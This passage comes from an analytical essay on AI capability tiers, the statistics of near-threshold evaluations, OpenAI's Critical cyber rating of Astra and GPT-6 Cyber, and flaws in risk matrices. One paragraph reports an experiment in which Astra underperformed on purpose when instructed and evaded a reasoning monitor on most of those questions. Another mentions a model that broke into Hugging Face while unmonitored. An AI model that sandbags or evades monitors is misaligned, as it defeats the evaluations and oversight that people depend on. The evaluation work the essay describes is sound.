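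If the limit on estimated harm is 100, safeguards that lower the estimate from 101 to 99 are enough to permit deployment, and the developer may have little reason to reduce harm further. A report that includes the estimates from before and after the safeguards would show whether the developer stopped just below the limit.

The statement also makes sense only for tiers of residual risk, since safeguards leave a capability tier where it was.

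### The open-ended top tier and GPT-6 Cyber

The top tier usually has a lower cut point and no upper one. A safeguard that removes 90% of harm was enough for every model between 1 and 100, but no fixed percentage is enough for every model above 100, because some possible model would still exceed the limit.

A tier is enough to decide whether to deploy as long as the top tier means "stop". A developer that will never release a Critical model doesn't need to know which of two Critical models is worse. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. That description was stricter than OpenAI's own framework, under which the halt at Critical is temporary.

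For a few weeks in August 2026, the risk level distinguished a model OpenAI released from one it delayed. OpenAI held back Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Days later, it released GPT-5.6-Cyber for security professionals, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. OpenAI had also tested that model and placed it at High but below Critical, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

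OpenAI then released Astra, which was rated Critical for cybersecurity, in September. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol later that month. That made four released models rated Critical, the top level for cybersecurity.

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including tasks that Astra did not refuse. This suggests that fewer refusals don't fully explain the difference. Both models are at the Critical level, so a reader who sees only the level can't tell that their performance differs.

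The level changed between GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had rated High, and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. On ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability in a remote target, the score rose from 32.1% to 48.5%. But a gain of similar size can also occur within the top tier. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. The two tests differ, so their percentage points aren't directly comparable, but the second shows how much scores can vary within one level.

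The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found another difference on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, never did. The success results match the levels, but the costs don't. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, against $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs with GPT-6 Astra or 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

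The Critical models fairly clearly differ, but these results don't give the size of the difference in harm. AISI switched the models' safeguards off, no human defenders responded to the attacks, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The gap also varies between tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average in long attack scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%, but the gap was smaller on short individual tasks, where both models already did well. thezvi notes that Irregular's later results showed no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

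OpenAI did not treat them alike:

- It released GPT-6 Astra broadly, but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.
- It offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access programme for approved security work, with plans to include the programme's other customers later.
- It gave ordinary ChatGPT subscribers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, with stricter default limits on high-risk requests. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

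A rule that used only the level would have produced the same arrangement for all four models, so OpenAI must have relied on something else, such as the purpose of each model, the test results or the available safeguards.

The natural fix is to add a level above Critical, and thezvi suggests that OpenAI should perhaps test for one. Infobae reports that no model managed to attack a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, so success on such targets could mark the threshold for the new level. But an extra level would improve decisions only if OpenAI responded to it differently, and the new top level would be open-ended too.

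### The case for committing in advance

By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, it has spent a great deal of money on it, and a competitor may be about to launch. If the risk limit is 10 and the estimate is 12, someone will argue that 12 is close enough. A developer that has already published its tiers and its planned response to each can still make that argument, but acting on it would break a public commitment.

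Koessler and colleagues argue for setting limits on risk in advance because such limits can prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable and ensure that companies act on their risk estimates. The same reasoning applies to tiers, which Caputo and colleagues say force managers to decide beforehand which levels are serious or unacceptable. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the code, calls its tiers a form of pre-commitment. Companies have to decide early which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of deployment. OpenAI similarly says it published the first version of its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the current levels, so that it could plan its responses.

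Ordinal tiers are well suited to deployment commitments, which need a recognisable trigger and a specified response. Outsiders can check whether a developer did what it promised at the Critical tier without knowing how much worse Critical is than High.

But the check depends on how specific the promise is, and OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk doesn't define what is sufficient. Papadatos finds the same gap in the EU code, which lets companies decide how to categorise risk and what level is acceptable.

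Committing early to a particular safeguard can also lock in the wrong response, since one that looked sensible in 2023 may be a poor choice for a model in 2026. Koessler and colleagues count this in favour of limits on risk, which let a company use whatever safeguards work best at the time. But a company could also appear to meet the limit by underestimating the risk, whereas a named safeguard is much easier to check. The choice between the two therefore depends mainly on how far one trusts the estimates.

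### The value judgement inside a cut point

Critics can object that a cut point makes a decision about acceptable harm look like a technical finding. When tiers are set on a scale of harm, a reader can still infer part of that decision. If a tier covers harms from 1 to 100, a developer that deploys everything in it must be willing to accept a harm of 100, and one that holds back the whole tier must have a limit below 100. A reader can't infer this from a capability cut point, which reads as a description of what a model can do.

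Every release involves such a decision. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. To judge that increase acceptable, the company has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and decide how to handle uncertainty in all of these. More thorough testing can reduce the uncertainty, but it can't determine how much a given benefit should count against a given number of deaths.

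How a company sets the limit may also favour one ethical view over another. A limit on expected harm mostly reflects concern for overall welfare. Someone who cares about fairness might want a lower limit where the harm would fall on especially vulnerable people. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities already face stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

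Caputo and colleagues say that the cut points should depend on society's tolerance for risk, which researchers might learn about from surveys or the risks people already choose to take. They see who sets the levels as a political question, and note that governments have so far left it to the companies. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set them.

A limit of $10 million is as much a value judgement as a limit of "High", so replacing tiers with numbers would not remove the judgement. The objection is strongest against cut points given without reasons. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They don't recommend relying directly on risk estimates yet, because the estimates are unreliable and a strict limit could tempt companies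 to produce artificially low ones.

Deriving a capability threshold from a stated risk limit seems a sensible compromise. The limit is a value judgement that others can read and dispute, and evaluators can test whether a model has reached the capability threshold. But the threshold depends on a risk model that estimates how much risk a given capability creates. If that model underestimates risk by a factor of ten, the threshold will be too high, and the developer may follow its own rule while releasing models well above its risk limit.

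## How should a result near a boundary be classified?

A tier can guide a deployment decision only if evaluators have put the model in the right one. They can't observe the tier directly, so they infer it from the successes and failures in a set of test runs. Near a cut point, a few runs with different outcomes could change the rating. Putting the model in the wrong tier is harmless if both tiers lead to the same decision, but developers usually put a cut point where the decision changes.

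### From test runs to a tier

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one procedure. Evaluators sort their tasks by difficulty, with several different tasks at each level. They run the model on every task more than once, because it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. They then plot the percentage of successful attempts at each level against difficulty. The curve usually falls from near 100% to near zero as difficulty increases. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate the evaluators chose beforehand, such as 10%. The cut points come from a separate study of how attackers could use the model.

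Suppose Tier 2 begins at difficulty 3 and Tier 3 at difficulty 6, and two models get these success rates.

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100% | 95% | 85% | 60% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Model Y | 100% | 80% | 45% | 25% | 20% | 12% | 4% |

At a preset rate of 10%, X gets as far as difficulty 5 and Y as far as difficulty 6, so X is in Tier 2 and Y is in Tier 3. At a preset rate of 50%, X gets as far as difficulty 4 and Y only as far as difficulty 2. X stays in Tier 2, but Y falls to Tier 1. The choice of rate moves Y by two tiers and reverses the order of the models. (The example uses the last level at which a model reaches the rate. The difficulty levels may be only ordinal, so a value such as 5.5 could mislead in the same way as "Tier 2.5".)

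Irregular concedes that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but defends doing so because decisions often need a single number. The loss here is considerable, because neither the level nor the tier shows that X is reliable on moderate tasks and nearly useless on hard ones, while Y is erratic across most of the range.

The right threshold for the success rate depends on how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back. An attacker who can retry freely, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts at 10% each. Even 10% may be too high a threshold for that attacker, since 230 attempts at 1% each give the same chance. If the first failure alerts the defenders, 50% may be a better threshold. Evaluators should choose the threshold before they see the results, or they could pick whichever one gives the tier they want.

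### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a model fails all 20 runs at difficulty 6. A model with a true success rate of 10% would do the same about 12% of the time, so the evaluators can't yet be confident that this model's true rate is below 10%.

A one-sided 95% upper bound makes this precise. It is the success rate *p* at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

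*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model never succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 13.9% after 20 runs and 9.5% after 30, so only the 30-run test supports the claim "below 10%". A single success in 30 runs would raise the bound to 14.9%, and the test would no longer support the claim. With more runs, the bound can stay below 10% even if the model succeeds a few times.

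| Runs at this difficulty | Most successes that still support "below 10%" | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Even zero is not enough | – |
| 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 300 | 21 | 7% |

These figures assume independent runs and cover only the tasks in the test. If the 30 runs are ten attempts at each of three tasks, the figures put a bound on the model's average success rate across those three. They are much weaker evidence about a fourth task labelled equally difficult.

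Small sets of very hard tasks have the same problem. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Irregular reports that the model solved none of its seven "Elite" hacking challenges. If those seven were a random sample of such challenges, a model that could solve a third of all such challenges would have about a 6% chance of solving none of the seven.

### Why a low score may understate the model

More runs reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a test that fails to elicit what the model can do. Elicitation includes finding good prompts, giving the model suitable tools and allowing it enough time. A skilled attacker may later find a better method, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability.

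Time limits alone can change a result. When OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, the model first succeeded after 29 hours. A test with a 24-hour limit would have recorded a failure.

Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. OpenAI therefore calculated Astra's scores on four biology tests twice, once as measured and once with refusals counted as correct. The thresholds are OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High.

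| Test | Threshold | Score as measured | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two thresholds on its measured scores and three on its adjusted scores. The adjusted scores are probably too high, since Astra would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores.

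A model could also underperform deliberately. OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all such questions for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can underperform, not that it tends to, but this ability still weakens any argument that relies on a low score.

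OpenAI says in its governance framework that low scores on some tests can help rule a tier out, although passing those tests doesn't establish that a model has reached it. Such tests cover a skill that is necessary for the tier but not sufficient. For example, a model that can't troubleshoot a failed experiment is unlikely to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, but troubleshooting alone isn't enough because the model may still fail at other steps.

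### The cost of each mistake

Once the testing is done, some uncertainty remains and the evaluators still have to choose a tier. Let *q* be their probability that the model is above the cut point. There are two possible mistakes:

- Rating the model too high costs *C*_over, for example in delays and unnecessary restrictions. If the evaluators choose the higher tier, they make this mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)*C*_over.
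- Rating it too low costs *C*_under, the extra harm from protections that are too weak. If they choose the lower tier, they make this mistake with probability *q*, so its expected cost is *qC*_under.

The higher tier has the lower expected cost when (1 − *q*)*C*_over < *qC*_under. Rearranging gives the rule:

Use the higher tier when *q* > *C*_over / (*C*_over + *C*_under).

If rating a model too high is as bad as rating it too low, evaluators should use the higher tier when the probability that the model belongs there exceeds 50%. If rating it too low is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%, so they should use the higher tier even if they are 98% sure that the model belongs in the lower one.

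This is a stricter standard than the 95% bound. To apply the rule, evaluators need a probability that the model is above the cut point, which depends partly on what they believed about the model before the test. Suppose they start by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* straight failures, the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% is 0.9^(*n*+1). That is about 11% after 20 runs and 3.8% after 30. Both are well above the 1% trigger, so the model goes in the higher tier despite never succeeding. Getting below 1% would take 43 straight failures. If the model's predecessor had almost no ability at these tasks, the evaluators could reasonably start from a lower probability and need fewer runs.

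The tier order shows that Critical is worse than High, but not how much worse it is to miss a Critical model than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the trigger for a Critical rating is a 10% chance that the model is Critical, but if it is 999 times as bad, the trigger is 0.1%. Two developers could therefore agree that a model has a 2% chance of being Critical and still rate it differently, because they disagree about how bad a miss would be relative to a false alarm.

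*C*_under is also smaller than the total harm a Critical model could do, because it includes only the extra harm from handling that model as High. It depends on how much weaker the protections at High are, and it is zero if both tiers trigger the same protections.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal tests had shown significant advances in Astra's coding and hacking. On 6 August, the company concluded from these results and from expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day.

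OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that testing continued. But because Astra might belong in that tier, OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused some work on it. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

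The precautions interrupted training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks. Its largest planned training run was also on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, so the Astra finding doesn't account for all of the lost time.

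The breach also illustrates the opposite mistake. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

Astra scored 100% when OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

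OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on real, well-defended software. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra's attack on a browser succeeded after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On an operating system, Astra found unknown flaws and turned one into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control, all in less than 12 hours.

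On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. One of the two ways to reach that level requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems. The attacks on the browser and the operating system are strong evidence, but they cover only two systems. Irregular's tests added successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in those tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of Astra's successes was against a fully hardened target.

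Whether this amounts to "many" depends partly on what the word means, which more testing can't settle. There is some doubt that Astra literally met the definition, but the published results give very little basis for ruling it out, so the rating would clearly be right under a 1% trigger.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, after judging its safeguards sufficient. In a test of attempts to trick the models into harmful hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. If the rating was too high, users would therefore face some of this disruption unnecessarily.

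### Safety margins

A safety margin is a deliberate allowance that places uncertain cases in the higher tier. Caputo and colleagues recommend matching its size to the measurement error in each area of risk. In the table of test runs above, a result supports "below 10%" if the model has no successes in 30 runs or succeeds in at most 7% of 300 runs. Ten times as many runs therefore reduce the margin from ten percentage points to three.

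Caputo and colleagues also want larger margins at higher tiers, where mistakes are more severe, and stronger evidence from anyone who proposes to reduce those margins. The cost rule supports this only if *C*_under grows faster than *C*_over. It probably does in most cases, but false alarms also have larger consequences at higher tiers, since only a Critical classification requires OpenAI to halt development. If both costs grow tenfold, the trigger stays the same.

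Margins can also accumulate without anyone intending it. A tester might count refusals as correct answers, a colleague might set a low threshold to be careful, and a review group might then choose the higher tier because it is still unsure. Each step is reasonable, but together they may imply a trigger far below what the consequences justify. Stating the trigger as a probability would let people check whether this has happened.

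### Treating a tier as reached until testing rules it out

OpenAI's governance framework describes a stronger form of precaution. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

This rule is sensible partly because a test score may understate a model's ability, so a lack of evidence for the higher tier is weak evidence against it. A provisional rating is easier to reverse than a mistaken release. If further tests had shown that Astra was below Critical, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work. If it had treated Astra as High and been wrong, someone might have stolen or misused the model before the company found out. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which usually has the most to gain from a lower rating.

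Taken literally, though, the rule would put almost every model in the top tier, because the upper bound never reaches zero, however many times a model fails. "Ruled out" has to mean that the probability is below some number, and OpenAI's frameworks don't give one.

OpenAI doesn't apply the rule literally either. It decided that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology because the model scored below the company's threshold on all four of its current tests for that level. In one, models predict which altered versions of a virus shell will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI describes as preliminary. The results may well be enough to rule out Critical, but that conclusion depends on where OpenAI set the threshold.

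### What a precautionary label reports

The main objection to precautionary ratings is that they make a capability tier's meaning less clear. If a 1% chance of being Critical is enough for a Critical rating, a model with a 2% chance gets the same label as one with a 98% chance. The label then reflects the evaluators' uncertainty as well as the model's capability.

The summary of findings in OpenAI's system card for Astra says that the model "reaches" High in biology. The detailed account says that OpenAI is treating it as High as a precaution, and that two of the three tests with results above their thresholds may no longer be informative. A reader who sees only the summary would reasonably think the evidence is firmer than it is.

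The blurring also matters later, because if a developer labels one model Critical as a precaution and its successor really is Critical, the label won't change when the danger does. People may also stop taking the label seriously. If models with a 2% chance of being Critical are all rated Critical, about 98 of every 100 of those ratings will be false alarms. That policy is still right when a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but to someone who doesn't know this, the evaluators will seem to be nearly always wrong.

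This is a good objection to the label, but not to the extra protection. A developer can apply the safeguards of one tier and separately report its best estimate of which tier the model belongs in. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it handled Astra as a possible Critical model for almost four weeks without claiming that it was one.

An evaluation report could do the same with one extra line, such as "probably High, 5% chance of Critical, handled as Critical until further tests". This would also make later changes easier to understand. OpenAI says laboratory studies may still change its conclusion about Astra's biology rating, and if the rating falls, readers should be able to tell that the change came from new evidence about the same model.

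## What is lost when likelihood, severity or several capabilities are combined into one tier?

Many risk tiers combine two or more judgements. The usual tool for this is a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and severity on the other. An assessor places each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour or number becomes the hazard's tier. Some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

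Risk matrices are most appealing when there is little numerical data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists them among the common techniques for combining qualitative values, and notes that unlikely but severe harms often have little or no historical data. Some developers also do arithmetic on the ratings. For example, one developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for its likelihood, severity and difficulty of observation.

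### A smaller risk with a higher score

Suppose a matrix has three likelihood bands and three severity bands, each set numbered 1 to 3, and the assessor multiplies the two numbers. Each cell covers a range of expected deaths.

| Likelihood | 0–10 deaths (1) | 10–1,000 deaths (2) | Over 1,000 deaths (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100% (3) | 0–10 | 5–1,000 | Over 500 |
| 10–50% (2) | 0–5 | 1–500 | Over 100 |
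| 0–10% (1) | 0–1 | 0–100 | Anything above 0 |

A 9% chance of 900 deaths scores 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which multiply to 2, and its expected harm is 81 deaths. A 60% chance of 9 deaths scores 3 for likelihood and 1 for severity, which multiply to 3, and its expected harm is 5.4 deaths. The second hazard gets the higher combined score even though the first has 15 times the expected deaths.

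Scoring the severity bands as 1, 10 and 100 would rank this pair correctly, with 10 for the first hazard and 3 for the second. But a 1% chance of 11 deaths would also score 10, even though its expected harm is only 0.11 deaths. The two cells cover overlapping ranges of expected harm, 0–100 and 0–10, so whichever cell the assessor places higher, some pairs of hazards will be in the wrong order.

The order of the bands guarantees that one hazard has greater expected harm than another only if it is in a higher band for both likelihood and severity. In a three-by-three matrix, that is true of 9 of the 36 pairs of different cells. A higher band for one isn't enough, even if the hazards share a band for the other. For example, a 51% chance of 11 deaths is in the same likelihood band as a 99% chance of 9 deaths and in a higher severity band, but its expected harm is 5.6 deaths, compared with 8.9.

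Hazards in the same cell can differ even more. A one-in-a-million chance of 2,000 deaths and a 9% chance of a million deaths both score 3, but the expected deaths are 0.002 and 90,000. Cox (2008) calls this range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

Published standards have the same problem. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example of Cox's that uses an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band, but the standard rates the first machine Medium, because each spill counts as negligible, and the second High.

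Expected harm isn't the only reasonable measure of risk. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk also depends on how the decision-maker values the possible outcomes, and that a matrix leaves those values out unless the decision-maker sets its colours and scores. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify the ranking in the first example, because someone who especially dreads large disasters would object even more to ranking 9 probable deaths above a 9% chance of 900.

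Wall's example from the US Army shows that the choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two risks. The Army's matrix gives severity a weight of 0.6 and likelihood a weight of 0.4, and no reason is given for these weights. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, and a negligible event that is almost certain scores 2.6. With equal weights, the catastrophe would score 2.5 and the negligible event 3.0.

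### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. He also worked out what a matrix would have to look like to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions, which apply to a matrix with green, yellow and red cells:

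- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell is a larger risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a hazard whose likelihood and severity both rise steadily can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks get the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Hazards with the same expected harm lie on a curve, because likelihood has to fall as severity rises to keep their product the same, but the edges of the cells are straight. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, a curve through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green hazards would then be worse than some red ones, so red and green cells can't share an edge. The bottom row and left column can't contain red cells either, because every cell there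 includes risks as small as some in the green corner.

In a three-by-three matrix with equally wide bands, only one colouring meets all three conditions. It has green cells in the left column and bottom row, a red cell at the top right, and yellow in the other three cells.

Even this matrix can put a risk with lower expected harm in a higher tier. If likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, a 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green, with an expected harm of 0.30, while a 35% chance of a harm of 0.35 is yellow, with an expected harm of about 0.12. Cox's conditions prevent such reversals between red and green, but not those that involve yellow.

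They also assume that severity has a maximum, but the top band in the matrix of deaths above has no upper limit. With Cox's colouring, a 9% chance of a million deaths would be green and a 60% chance of 1,100 deaths would be red. The assessor could colour the low-probability, high-severity corner yellow instead, but yellow would then include everything from almost no risk to the largest risk on the chart. Unlikely AI catastrophes, a main concern of the developers' frameworks, belong in that corner.

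### Worse than a coin toss

Cox warns that matrices can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be less likely. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits both scales at 0.5 and rates a hazard Low if it is below 0.5 on both, Medium if it is above on one, and High if it is above on both. Suppose also that each hazard's likelihood and severity add to 0.8.

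| Likelihood | Severity | Tier | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Medium | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Low | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | Medium | 0.07 |

The product is largest when the two numbers are equal, and the matrix rates those balanced hazards Low. Every Low hazard in this set is a larger risk than every Medium one. Whenever two hazards have different tiers, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order, whereas random guessing would be right half the time.

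Real hazards won't fall on such a neat line. If likelihood and severity are unrelated, then of two hazards in different tiers, the one in the higher tier will usually be the greater risk. But Eight to Late points out that likelihood and severity are quite often negatively correlated, because many situations mix frequent minor problems with rare severe ones.

### Matrices in the oil and gas industry

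Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied how engineers use risk matrices in practice. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their review for petroleum engineers. They searched an industry database, found 527 papers, and kept 30 that were published since 2000, recommended risk matrices as best practice and showed one in use.

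Most of the 30 risk matrices had inconsistent colours. For example, some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones. Open-ended top categories were another problem because they gave very different losses the same score. If the top category starts at $20 million, a loss just above that amount scores the same as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly the size of BP's loss from the Macondo blowout.

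Five of the papers numbered their levels downwards, with 1 as the worst. When likelihood and severity are multiplied, the direction of the numbering can change how hazards rank, even if their ratings stay the same. For example, one hazard might have low likelihood and high severity, while another is medium on both. If 3 is the worst level, they score 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the medium hazard ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst level, they score 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4, but lower scores are now worse, so the severe hazard ranks as worse.

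Small changes to the cut points could also change priorities greatly. The researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. That doesn't prove matrices make decisions worse, since people meeting without one might rely on even vaguer impressions.

### How the level numbers mislead

The UK National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country, uses five likelihood bands, with probabilities in each band about five times those in the band below. If the severity bands also rise fivefold, levels 1 to 5 on each scale represent relative sizes of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625.

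A hazard at level 1 for likelihood and level 5 for severity has a relative risk of 1 × 625 = 625. A hazard at level 3 for both has the same relative risk, 25 × 25 = 625. Multiplying the level numbers instead gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second, so the rare catastrophe looks much less serious than an equal risk in the middle of the chart.

Adding the level numbers gives 6 for both. Addition works here because the levels behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they stand for. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, similarly adds its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. Krisper objects that ordinal scales allow neither addition nor multiplication. He is right unless someone has shown that every step on every scale represents the same factor. Even then, each band covers a fivefold range, so a hazard's true risk could be anywhere in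 a 25-fold range. A hazard whose total is one point higher than another's can therefore have the lower true risk, but this can't happen with a two-point difference unless one of the bands is open-ended.

The developer that scores hazards from 1 to 64 may have the same problem. If each of its three factors runs from 1 to 4, a hazard at level 3 on all of them scores 27. A hazard at level 4 for severity and difficulty of observation but level 1 for likelihood scores only 16. Yet if each step up on any factor multiplied the risk by the same amount, the two hazards would be equally risky.

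Readers also struggle with these numbers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, using hypothetical floods and a matrix modelled on the National Risk Register. In the second experiment, the researchers told all participants that each level was five times as large as the last, but labelled the levels 1 to 5 for some and 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 for others. On 18 questions comparing risks, the 1-to-5 group averaged 7.6 correct answers and the 1-to-625 group averaged 10.4. The gap remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer just by reading the new labels.

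People apparently tend to treat the steps as equal even after being told otherwise. The better labels helped a lot, but participants still got over 40% of the comparisons wrong. In the first experiment, a standard matrix was not significantly better than a short paragraph of text.

An AI developer can't copy the improved labels without knowing the ratios between its own levels, because a label of 625 is accurate only if the top level is 625 times the bottom one.

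### A matrix that avoids one kind of reversal

Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, propose a better design for weather warnings in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. At the Bureau, a matrix might determine whether the public gets a yellow, orange or red warning.

The usual practice is to mark a single cell for each hazard. But a storm doesn't have one severity. It might bring moderate, severe or extreme rain, each with its own probability, and a forecaster who has to choose one of these loses the rest. Separating the outcomes into exclusive categories creates another problem:

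| Forecast | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 9% | 9% | None |
| B | 11% | 0% | 0% | Yellow |

In this example, a warning requires at least a 10% chance in a single category. Forecast A is clearly more threatening, with a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, but it triggers no warning because that probability is spread across three categories.

Taggart and Wilke solve this with nested categories, such as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse". The forecaster gives a likelihood for each category, and the highest warning level among the resulting cells applies. Forecast A becomes 27%, 18% and 9%, so it gets at least a yellow warning. The warning level also never falls as likelihood or severity rises along the grid.

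The likelihood cut points can be set by how bad each mistake would be, as with uncertain tiers. In one example, failing to warn a fictitious town that a river will rise above 4 metres is about three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for warning is a 25% probability. The same work also provides a way to score forecasters against what happened, which gives them a reason to report the probabilities they actually believe.

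This design turns the matrix into a set of threshold decisions without calculating expected harm. It needs a probability for each level of severity. Weather agencies can get these probabilities from forecasting models and check them against thousands of rainy days. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they would have to rely much more on expert judgement.

### Tiers that join several capabilities

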